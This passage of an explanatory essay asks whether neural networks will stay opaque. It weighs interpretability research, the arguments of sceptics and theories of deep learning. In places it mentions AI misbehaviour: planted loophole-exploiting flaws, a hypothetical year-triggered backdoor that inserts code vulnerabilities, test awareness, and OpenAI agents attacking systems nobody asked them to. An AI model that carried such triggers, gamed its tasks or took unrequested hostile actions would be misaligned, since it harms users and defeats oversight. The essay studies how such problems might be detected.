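Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A single neuron can be read in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when only the second is 1, 1.1 when only the first is 1, and 2.0 when both are 1. If every activation above 0.5 counts as "true", the neuron computes "first or second". With a threshold of 1.0, its output matches the first input, and with a threshold of 1.5, it computes "first and second". Six neurons with three readings each would have 729 combinations, though many would be inconsistent. The researchers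 kept only the combinations in which every neuron's label followed correctly from the labels of the neurons before it. This left an average of 535.8 combinations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. They tested each place by changing its activity and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. This is a demanding test, similar to swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it still left 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

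Other networks gave similar results. When the researchers widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they had to leave out the larger circuits. No network had exactly one reading. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One result, however, suggests that a network with more to do may have fewer possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks, so it might have fewer rival explanations for each ability than a toy network would suggest. The researchers reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to demonstrate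 it.

Part of the ambiguity comes from the kind of explanation they allowed. The neuron in the example above roughly adds its two inputs, and that description is true wherever one draws the line. It has three possible readings only because the explanation must treat it as a logic gate. The 85 circuits pose a separate problem. Each is a part of the network that could do the job alone, but the full network also uses other neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well. They doubt that simplicity alone would be enough to choose between explanations, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

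We may not have to choose between rival explanations of a network. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Having both does not make the motion of the planets harder to understand. Rival explanations are a problem when they agree in every test so far but make different predictions about a case nobody has tried. An inspector who relied on the wrong one could approve a network that fails in that case.

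### The premise about human minds

These results set limits for any explainer, human or not. A mind with a perfect memory would have the same number of short programs to work with, a machine searching for circuits would face the same NP-hard problems, and a superhuman reader would find the same 85 circuits in the XOR network. The limits apply to explanations that must be perfect, as small as possible, or obtainable by a single method that works for every network.

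To derive a capacity limit, one has to add a premise about how much people can handle. Rao builds one into his definitions, using a threshold of k bits to represent the cognitive capacity available to understand a function. Suzuki and Wang appeal to reading speed and memory, but both describe what one person can absorb alone. The premise would have to be that the shortest explanation good enough for understanding is too long for people to use, even with notes, computers and colleagues.

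Cognitive closure requires that at least one of a network's abilities can be explained only with a concept no human can form. No theorem about the length of explanations or the difficulty of finding them implies this, and an ability could meet the condition even if its explanation were short and easy to find.

Kolmogorov complexity is also badly suited to detecting such a concept. Two minds with different stocks of concepts are a little like two programming languages. An explanation that is short in one is longer in the other by at most the length of the translator between them. If the translator is short, humans could learn the other mind's concept from its definition. But the translator might be too long to learn, or people might be able to apply it step by step without ever seeing the point of it. Which of these is true depends on how human minds form concepts, so finding out requires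 studying people as well as networks.

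## Why do some researchers think complexity makes the opacity permanent?

Some researchers expect large networks to stay opaque because the networks resemble the weather, ecosystems and brains, which nobody explains part by part. This reasoning does not depend on a theorem. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott made this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. The essay gives five arguments, which differ in strength and in the kind of limit they would establish.

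### Countless weak connections

Hendrycks and Hiscott call a system complex if it has a huge number of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Such a system has properties that small groups of its parts lack. Meteorologists therefore don't forecast rain by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Neural networks are complex in this sense, so Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain them from the smallest parts up.

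How much this matters depends on how evenly the influence is spread. Suppose the features behind an answer contribute 10 units of input in total. If 1,000 features contribute 0.01 each, the ten largest account for 1%, so no short list of features can explain the answer. If the largest contributes 5 and each one after it contributes half as much as the one before, the ten largest account for 99.9%. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like the second case, since a small share of the features accounts for most of the behaviour the graphs explain. But the method favours descriptions with few active features, and the many prompts on which it gave little insight may be closer to the first case.

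Many weak influences can also make a system easier to describe if they average out, as they do in a gas. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability already study structures larger than single weights or neurons, since a feature is usually a pattern across many neurons. The comparison with weather is therefore a good argument against explaining a model one weight at a time, but a weaker one against explaining it through features and circuits.

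Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that we can learn less from single components than from how the components are organised. But the finding may only show that the layers overlap in what they do. That kind of redundancy doesn't make a system mysterious, since we understand airliners that can fly on one of their two engines.

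Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to a similar argument, that faithful explanations become too complex to be useful as systems grow. He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems and that biologists are not discouraged from studying much messier ones.

### The driver and the parking space

Many drivers can't say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described such cases by saying that we know more than we can tell. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if people cannot fully explain their own decisions, they are unlikely to explain those of a similarly complex model. They also say it is only an assumption that a model reasons through specific processes humans could grasp.

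This compares introspection with investigation. Most cyclists can't say how they stay upright, but measuring their movements can show that they steer in the direction of a fall. A psychologist who could return a driver to the same moment a thousand times, each time moving a tree or a neighbouring car, might learn a great deal about why the driver chose a particular space. Researchers routinely run the equivalent experiment on models, though it is impossible with a driver.

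The warning about assumptions is fair, but the opposite view is also an assumption. The network that adds numbers by placing them on circles turned out to use a process people could understand. Nobody knows how often the processes behind abilities such as translation will also be understandable.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers want an explanation short enough to use, ideally one that a person can hold in short-term memory. They doubt that anyone could reduce that much data to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

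Some researchers quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed asking a network why it decided that an image contained a pedestrian. If there were simple rules for deciding this, Hinton said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

A paragraph is an odd target for an explanation, because no science fits in one and it would be a billion times shorter than a terabyte. A library of 10,000 one-megabyte books would be 10 gigabytes, or 1% of a terabyte, and a community of specialists could know it between them. The length theorems don't rule out such a library, since they apply only to perfect explanations.

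A short explanation also doesn't have to be able to replace the model, just as a page can explain how a dictionary is arranged without containing its definitions. But some networks, such as the one that adds modulo 113, are much larger than their tasks require, because training finds a network that works, not necessarily the smallest one.

Hinton's remark has stronger support, because programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects and failed. Their failure makes it unlikely that a few rules about pixels would be enough, but it is weaker evidence against rules that build on other rules. "A pedestrian has a head above a body above legs" is simple, but a program can use it only if it can already detect heads and legs, which takes further rules. The full set might contain thousands of rules and exceptions, each easy to follow. Those programmers also had to invent their rules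 from scratch, whereas researchers can now study a system that works.

If no simple rules exist, even a superhuman reader won't find any. Hinton's remark therefore supports a limit on how simple an explanation can be, whoever is explaining. How much of a long explanation humans could use depends on their mental capacity.

### The cases that compression drops

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a shorter account of a model leaves out rare cases. In their view, much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. They cite New York University professor Bob Rehder, who warned that people seeking an explanation look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

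This worries people who work on safety because an explanation can be 99.9% accurate and still miss every dangerous response a model would give. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the model's response to 999,000 out of a million requests. If the model would respond dangerously to only 50 of the million, all 50 could be among the 1,000 that the explanation gets wrong, and it would then be no help in preventing harm.

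But people can choose what an explanation leaves out. A medicine leaflet, for example, lists rare allergic reactions but skips most of the chemistry. A good explanation can also reveal exceptions. OpenAI's researchers used their circuit for nested brackets to predict a failure that nobody had seen, and ARC derived the rare mistakes of a ten-weight network from its weights. Both models were small or specially trained, so these results don't show that anyone can do the same for a leading model.

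The objection also applies to the top-down alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which starts with representations, or patterns of activity spread across many neurons. In representation engineering, researchers might compare a model's activity during honest and dishonest answers, treat the average difference as a direction for honesty, and then strengthen it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack, and have removed knowledge with dangerous uses. But a single direction leaves out much more detail than a circuit does, and it too may miss rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott can accept some loss of detail because they want to control models, which they think doesn't require a mechanistic explanation.

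### A decade of disappointing methods

Their last argument is that past attempts to explain networks have a poor record. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps from one method barely changed when researchers replaced the learned values in layers of the network with random ones, so the maps could hardly reflect what the network had learned.

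In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model, and saw a clear pattern, but it vanished when they used sentences from another dataset. Two years later, DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott add the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders and call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

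Potts disagrees about how much interpretability research has achieved. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to build one of the best classifiers of the time. Later, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern by finding what followed it before, led to better designs for a different kind of language model. Potts uses a broad definition of interpretability, which makes successes easier to find, and he admits that he has no success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, with no analysis of the model's internal circuits as far as the public knows.

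This record of failures is strong evidence against relying on these methods soon. It is weaker evidence that the opacity is permanent, because each failure is specific to a particular method, and researchers found most of the failures by running better tests. The essay also predates OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and Anthropic's Jacobian lens. Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the practical conclusion that funders should spend less on mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it won't succeed. Google DeepMind's team made a similar choice later that year without claiming that success was impossible.

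### How far is this from cognitive closure?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument does not meet Vlerick and Boudry's three conditions for closure. The first is that the obstacle must lie in the knower, but Hendrycks and Hiscott locate it mostly in the network's size and tangled connections. Human memory matters to their argument, but that is a capacity limit. The second is that the obstacle must hold in principle, and they say only that a full account is probably intractable. The third is that it must be complete, but they expect people to keep learning about models by studying representations.

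Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to claiming closure when they discuss sparse autoencoders. They suggest that one possible reason for the poor results is that models don't operate on "a neat set of human-understandable concepts". Even if that is true, models might use concepts that people lack now but could learn. Closure requires concepts that people could never form, and they give no argument that a network uses any.

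### When the quickest prediction is to run the system

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from late 2022, starts from computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that there is no faster way to predict some processes than to run them. Other processes allow a shortcut, which is how astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be long before it gets there. The post argues that an advanced AI acting in the world will allow no such shortcut.

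Two cellular automata show the difference. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a rule for producing the next row. Under Wolfram's rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Under rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is 0 becomes 1 if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. A cell whose left neighbour is 1 becomes 1 only if it and its right neighbour are both 0. Both automata start with a single 1, and every cell outside the part shown is 0.

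| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. When the number of steps is a power of two, the row contains exactly two 1s, one on each side of the starting cell and that many cells away from it. After 1,048,576 steps, they are 1,048,576 cells to the left and right, and nobody has to compute the rows in between. Rule 30 is just as simple, but the values of its middle cell begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue with no obvious pattern. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for that cell, so people find its value after a million steps by computing the steps, though nobody has proved that this is necessary.

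If an AI agent and its surroundings behave like rule 30, the most efficient way to predict what the agent will do is to run it in exactly those surroundings. The post adds that researchers won't know the surroundings in advance, and that changing one starting cell can completely change how some automata develop. So even someone who knew the weights perfectly might not be able to predict how an agent would behave in a new situation.

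But rule 30 isn't opaque, because anyone who knows the rule can explain a cell's value by pointing to three cells in the row above. They just can't predict it quickly. The post itself quotes the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who say that people can often explain in hindsight what happened in a complex ecosystem even if they couldn't have predicted it. Irreducibility therefore limits what any explainer can predict, but it leaves open whether humans can understand the mechanism.

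People can also make coarse predictions when they can't make exact ones. Under rule 30, the cell just beyond each end of the pattern always becomes 1, so the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step. People can therefore predict, without computing a million rows, that after a million steps the pattern will be 2,000,001 cells wide with a 1 at both ends.

A commenter on the post made the same point with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. People can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. The commenter imagined researchers looking inside an unfamiliar chess network and finding that it searched ahead and gave high scores to winning positions. Without seeing a game, they could reasonably guess that it played well. Another commenter objected that the argument "proves much too much", because it would also make humans unpredictable. People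 routinely predict one another from their goals and habits.

The author partly accepted both points, having already written in the post that coarse models can make reliable but limited predictions. The post's best example is the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most species produce about as many males as females. If males are scarce, each one has more offspring on average, so parents that produce sons have more grandchildren, until the shortage disappears. This explanation predicts the ratio for a whole population but not the sex of the next offspring. In reply to the second commenter, the author said the main claim was that it is hard to read intentions from a brain alone. That claim is plausible, but it is much weaker than irreducibility, and better methods could overturn it.

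Coarse predictions would be more useful for some questions than for others. The author thinks that whether a model will ever deceive its users may depend on fine details of its internal activity, even though the question sounds coarse. Beckage and colleagues also warn that averaging works well for gases, because the molecules mix evenly, but less well for ecosystems, where local interactions matter. Networks may be more like ecosystems. One commenter saw predictability as a matter of degree, with ecology near the low end and chemistry much higher. Networks are as complicated as an ecosystem, the commenter noted, but experiments on them are easy to repeat, and nobody can say in advance which fact will matter more.

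The post's historical example, the Human Brain Project, supports pessimism less than the author intended. The project set out to simulate a brain at a cost of $1.6 billion, and the author blames its failure on irreducibility. But the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, one of the critics the post quotes, called the project's apparent goal "radically premature", which is a complaint about an immature science.

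### What one person can hold

In December 2025, a commenter raised a different objection under Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. The commenter called full understanding unattainable if it means that one person can answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The commenter's reason was that reality is very detailed, a model inherits much of that detail, and "a human can't contain all of it".

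A defender might require only that the person can answer any one question after looking up the relevant details. The commenter replied that a perfect answer still requires the whole model. Suppose someone asks whether a model will ever insert a vulnerability into code. A researcher could trace and understand each of the parts that write secure code, but some other part might override them when the prompt mentions a particular year. To be certain, the researcher has to show that no such part exists anywhere in the model.

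The defender could retreat again and accept good but imperfect arguments. The commenter used to be more hopeful about these, but now thinks two findings make them hard in practice. The first is that some attention heads push against the answer that other heads promote. The second is self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a disabled one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they disabled single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary training text. The compensation was usually incomplete, sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, and varied greatly from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

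The first step of the objection describes a limit on how much one person can hold in memory, which a mind with a larger memory would escape. The second step depends on the word "perfectly". Any explainer would have to rule out hidden structure, but a machine might be able to check every part, which a person could not do. Neither step involves a concept that humans can't form. The commenter still wants researchers to pursue most of the projects that Gao favours.

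Engineers who maintain large software face the same limit. An operating system can have 30 million lines of code. At two seconds a line, reading it all would take about eight years of full-time work, and nobody could remember it. Engineers still understand such systems in the ordinary sense, because the code has parts with narrow, documented connections. For example, an engineer can find out whether a calculator program can delete photographs without reading the calculator's code, by checking which files the operating system lets the program touch and that the code enforcing those permissions works.

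These answers aren't perfect either. In 2012, a flawed routine entered a release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library whose code anyone can read. The routine didn't check the length that a sender claimed for a message, so an attacker could overstate it and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the computer's private memory. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, went unreported for two years. By the commenter's standard, nobody understood OpenSSL during that time. Yet once engineers knew about the flaw, they could say exactly what was wrong and fix it with a short check. If software like this counts as understood, a network isn't incomprehensible just because nobody can hold every detail of it in mind.

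The comparison breaks down in a way that supports the commenter, because an ordinary trained network has no built-in barriers between its parts. A neuron can influence every neuron in the next layer, and superposition mixes unrelated features in the same neurons, so researchers have no equivalent of a list of permissions to check. *The limited upside of interpretability* draws the same contrast with modular software and predicts that making networks much more modular would reduce their abilities too much. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which are easier to read but need far more compute to run, give some support to that worry.

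## Why do others expect a science of neural networks?

Hendrycks and Hiscott judged interpretability by its disappointing results. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considered much the same research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years.

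### An MRI for AI

Amodei compared the goal to a medical scan. Developers would examine a leading model and have a high chance of finding out whether it tends to lie, seeks power or has weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. They would then correct the model and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. He warned against training a model directly on the scan's results, because the scan would then no longer be an independent check.

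Amodei's main reason for optimism was the pace of discovery. Until about 2020, researchers mostly studied image classifiers, where some neurons stood for recognisable things. A neuron that detected cars, for example, responded to wheels in the lower part of the car. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they could make no sense of most neurons because of superposition. Sparse autoencoders got around part of that problem, and Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers then found circuits, such as the one that leads from Dallas to Austin. Amodei said that a year before he wrote, nobody could trace a model's steps or find millions of concepts in it.

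That record is short. By his own figures, even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found would be at most 3% of them. Researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. His forecast assumes that better versions of the same methods will find most of the rest. The diminishing returns from larger transcoders give some reason to doubt this.

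Amodei also described an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools. So the tools can help, though the teams might have found the flaw without them.

Even if Amodei wins his bet, much of a model could remain unexplained. A radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how the brain remembers faces. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers could suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

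The bet runs until at least 2030, but Amodei also announced that Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Progress towards that goal is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a released model has. Developers can plant flaws in a model and count how many they find, but they can only plant flaws they have thought of.

In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aimed to have systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour in place by October 2026. It would check its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. Findings from interpretability would contribute to these assessments, which is a more modest role than the 2027 goal of detecting most problems. The year's research results also fall short of that goal. The Jacobian lens, for example, covers only a small part of what a model does.

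Meanwhile, Amodei has become more worried about the lack of time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He feared that AI could progress faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and proposed slowing down to gain perhaps a year or two. He thinks the extra time would help interpretability, among other things, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still counted developers' ability to look inside a model among the things that decide whether they lose control of it.

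One of his expectations from 2025 has not held up so far. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of truly compelling evidence that autonomous AI is dangerous, but one of the two things he said convinced him to call for a slower pace was visible from the outside. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

If AI advances faster than interpretability, people will lack explanations when they most need them. That would be a problem of timing, and it would be little evidence about whether humans can find the explanations.

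### Tests that every method fails

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for fully understanding neural networks, partly because he expects future systems to be very different from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning on a new kind of model. Someone who knows why a fix works has a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao's evidence is that researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing them more strictly. His team's weight-sparse models gave much smaller circuits than earlier work. In the older study of sentences such as the one about Emma and Jack, researchers tested the circuit by freezing everything outside it at its average over examples of the task. Every example contained two names, so the frozen parts could still carry that information. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of training text, which removes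 that information.

Nobody has an exact definition of full understanding, but Gao thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it, and suggests tests for features and circuits.

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "French text". Someone who sees only the label predicts how active the feature will be on new passages, say 1 for French and 0 for everything else. The researcher then replaces the feature's real values in the model with these predictions. If the feature was also weakly active on Latin, and later layers used that activity, the model will get worse at predicting Latin. The test therefore penalises a wrong label according to how much the mistake worsens the model's predictions.

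For circuits, Gao recommends a method called causal scrubbing. If an explanation implies that a neuron responds only to the type of quotation mark, replacing its activity with that from another sentence with the same type of mark should not affect the model's performance. Researchers make all the replacements that the explanation allows and check whether the model performs as well as before. Gao acknowledges that his team's test of frozen averages is weaker than causal scrubbing.

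Gao also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, on which better methods can score higher, and hope to move to stricter ones. But they have little incentive to do so, because repeating an old result under a stricter test gives them nothing that looks more impressive to publish. Gao thinks the field will have to value rigour more.

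A very low score isn't enough to tell how far a method is from working. Suppose a test replaces all 50 layers of a model with explanations, and the losses compound. If each explanation preserves 90% of the performance, only about 0.5% remains overall, but if each preserves 99%, about 61% remains. So a method that scores close to zero might need only a moderate improvement at each layer, or it might be missing something essential.

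Gao compares interpretability with research on AI's abilities, which advanced quickly even though people found general intelligence hard to define. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a model that solves more mathematics problems does something people already wanted, while a better score for feature labels is useful only if it reflects better understanding. In one study, these scores were often about as high for models with random weights as for trained ones.

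Gao's next milestone is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which he hopes would show researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He says that full understanding may be impossible, but that research means making big bets with big payoffs. Someone who put the chance of success at one in ten could accept that as a reason to try, and Gao does not estimate the chance himself.

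A mathematician commenting on the post asked whether researchers might explain a model's behaviour on every small region of its inputs and still lack an explanation that covers them all. Existing circuits are local in this way, since one closes quotation marks and another closes brackets. Many such circuits might pass Gao's tests one task at a time, yet leave people unsure what the model will do when a request combines several tasks.

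### A mechanics of learning

Some theorists expect a science that starts from training instead of the finished network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) predicts a mathematical theory, "learning mechanics", of how networks change as they learn. The theory would deliberately leave out most of the detail and predict overall quantities, such as a network's error or broad statistics of its weights, precisely enough for experiments to refute it.

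Simon and colleagues say that the central obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, by which they mean hidden information. The people who train a network choose the rule that changes its weights, whereas astronomers had to infer the laws of motion from the movements of the planets. The trainers still can't easily predict the result, because so many weights influence one another. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that simple regularities underlie this complexity.

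**Solvable cases.** Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. A network without activation functions only multiplies and adds, so it can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. But its weights multiply one another, which makes its training more interesting than its abilities. In the smallest case, two weights have to multiply to a target, s. If they start out small and equal and the steps are tiny, their product u grows at the rate

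du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Starting from 0.001, u gets halfway to a target of 3 in about 1.3 units of time, and halfway to a target of 1 in about 3.5. Larger networks of this kind also learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often learn simple patterns before complex ones.

**Limits.** Some networks are simpler to describe if theorists imagine them as infinitely wide, much as the gas law PV = nRT assumes infinitely many molecules but works for a real balloon. This work showed that a seemingly minor choice, how strongly to scale a network's output, can determine whether training produces new features for researchers to find. In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. With a small multiplier on its output, its neurons grew and lined up with those three. With a multiplier 300 times as large, its weights barely moved, although the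 error still fell.

A language model's error on new text falls along an empirical power law as engineers increase its computing power, data or parameters. Each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same percentage, but nobody can yet reliably predict that percentage from the data and the architecture.

Engineers used to choose many training settings by trial and error. One is the learning rate, which determines the size of each step of gradient descent. Under the standard scheme, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers can't find the best rate for a large model by testing a small, cheap one. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and the steps with width so that the best rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can now carry it over from a small model to a large one. The theory strictly covers only infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully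 explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

**Universal behaviour.** Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal activity becomes more similar to that of vision models. But the similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and Simon and colleagues say nobody knows how widely the pattern holds.

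### Why sharpness settles near 2/η

One of the empirical laws shows what such a theory can explain. It concerns sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and a loss of ½sθ². A graph of this loss is a bowl with its lowest point at zero, and s is its sharpness. The slope at θ is sθ, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of η changes the weight to

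θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5. The weight jumps from one side of the bowl to the other, but it gets closer to the bottom each time. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it lands farther from the bottom each time. At the boundary, a sharpness of 20 (2/η), the weight jumps between the same two points forever.

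A real network has many weights, and its sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where the loss curves most. Researchers trained three kinds of network on small photographs, using every photograph in every step. The sharpness rose gradually until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or slightly above that value. When they changed the learning rate η, the sharpness leveled off at the new value of 2/η.

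The simple bowl can't explain the plateau, since it predicts that training will break down above 2/η. But in a real network, the curvature depends on the weights. If the curvature s is itself a second weight, then raising it by one unit raises the loss by ½θ², so every step of gradient descent lowers s by η × ½θ². The further θ is from the bottom, the more s falls.

If θ starts at 2 and s at 21, with the learning rate still at 0.1, the sharpness is above the boundary of 20, so the jumps grow. After four steps, θ is about 2.6 and s has fallen to 19.96, just below the boundary, and the jumps begin to shrink. In a real network, other effects of training keep pushing the sharpness up, so it stays near 20.

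Theorists published a general account of this mechanism in 2022. Later work used the same idea to model the whole path of the weights, and its predictions closely matched experiments on realistic networks. Theorists still lack a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place, except in simplified networks.

Researchers noticed a regularity, and others explained much of it with mathematics that people can follow, as one would hope in an immature science. But the same law holds for networks that recognise birds and networks that recognise lorries, so a person who measures the sharpness during such a plateau can work out the learning rate but learns almost nothing about how the network recognises a bird.

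### Answers to the sceptics

Simon and colleagues respond to several arguments that a theory of deep learning is impossible. One is that competent people have looked for decades and would have found one by now. They reply that the practical success of deep networks is recent, and that some regularities, such as the growing similarity between models, appeared only with the larger models of the last few years. They add that the field has attracted many more people, including physicists and neuroscientists, and that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. These replies weaken the case for a permanent limit, but the search could still fail.

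A second objection is that theorists understand only systems that are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that working up to language models will be hard and slow. For the near term, they point to partial theories that already help engineers, such as the rules for learning rates. They add that knowing the basic objects can help a science long before it explains everything built from them. Chemists and biologists, for example, rely on the fact that matter consists of atoms.

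Other critics say that researchers need a theory of data instead. A model trained on English learns patterns that exist in English, and a theory of gradient descent alone could not predict them. Simon and colleagues accept this and include a theory of data in their project. This is a large concession because they would need a mathematical description of the structure in human language, and much of the existing theory assumes far simpler data.

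### Steam engines and the genetic code

Steam engines worked long before anyone had a good theory of heat. They helped inspire thermodynamics, which explained much more than engines. Simon and colleagues cite this history, along with the development of aerodynamics after the first aeroplanes, as a precedent for neural networks. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics more than a century later, in 1824. But like vaccination and fermentation, these are selected cases, so they can't show how often a theory is eventually found for something that already works.

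Thermodynamics is also a guide to what such a theory would explain. Carnot argued that the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern terms, the limit is

1 − T₁/T₂,

where T₁ is the lower temperature and T₂ the higher, both counted from absolute zero. An engine that works between 20 °C and 100 °C can turn at most about 21% of its heat into work. This is true of every engine, whatever its design, so it can't explain why one particular engine has started to knock. A mechanic can find the cause by using what engineers know about its valves and pistons. Nobody designed the features and circuits of a language model, so a thermodynamics of learning would still leave people without the mechanic's knowledge.

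A gas is also easier to average over than a trained network. A gas stays the same if two identical molecules change places, but what a network computes depends on how its weights are arranged. Simon and colleagues want to predict internal activity and performance as well as statistics of the weights, but they are mainly looking for broad averages.

They expect biology to supply a model for the rest. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is the psychology. Molecular biology shows how well physics and biology can work together. X-ray methods from physics helped to reveal the structure of DNA in 1953, and biologists worked out the genetic code in the 1960s. DNA has 64 possible three-letter "words", each of which stands for one of 20 amino acids or marks the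 end of a protein. With a table of these words, biologists can work out the chain of amino acids that a gene specifies in almost any living thing.

Nobody has found a comparable table for neural networks. Living things share the genetic code because they inherited it from common ancestors, but two networks with different random starting weights have no such ancestor. They may still come to resemble each other because they learn from similar data, as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes in the same seas. Simon and colleagues also make this comparison with convergent evolution. It is uncertain how far the comparison holds, since even small networks that did modular addition used either the Clock or the Pizza method depending on their attention layers. The genetic code also didn't explain whole organisms, and biologists who have read all the genes of *C. elegans* still can't derive its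 behaviour from them.

### What would the theory explain about one model?

A theory of training and averages would not explain what one particular model is doing. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Suppose one prompt in a million mentions the year that triggers the model to insert vulnerabilities into code. Even if this raised the model's loss on those prompts by 1, its average loss would rise by only 0.000001. Predicting average loss to five decimal places would be a major achievement, but it would not reveal the vulnerability.

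Amodei lists snowflakes and economies among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Physicists can explain why snowflakes have six arms, but not why a particular flake has a side branch at a certain spot. If people understood neural networks to the same degree, they would have a science of them, even though the circuits of any one model could still be opaque.

Theory could help with those circuits indirectly. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that features correspond to directions in a model's activity. A theory might establish when training produces such features, which would help researchers identify the causes of an autoencoder's error. Defining a feature exactly is one of ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be able to solve in the next decade.

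Theorists have helped to develop a tool that already applies to individual models. When a network's weights change only slightly, its output changes roughly in proportion, and researchers can use this approximation to estimate which training examples most influenced a particular answer. This reduces what Søgaard calls training-opacity, because it suggests where the answer came from, but it doesn't show how the model computed the answer.

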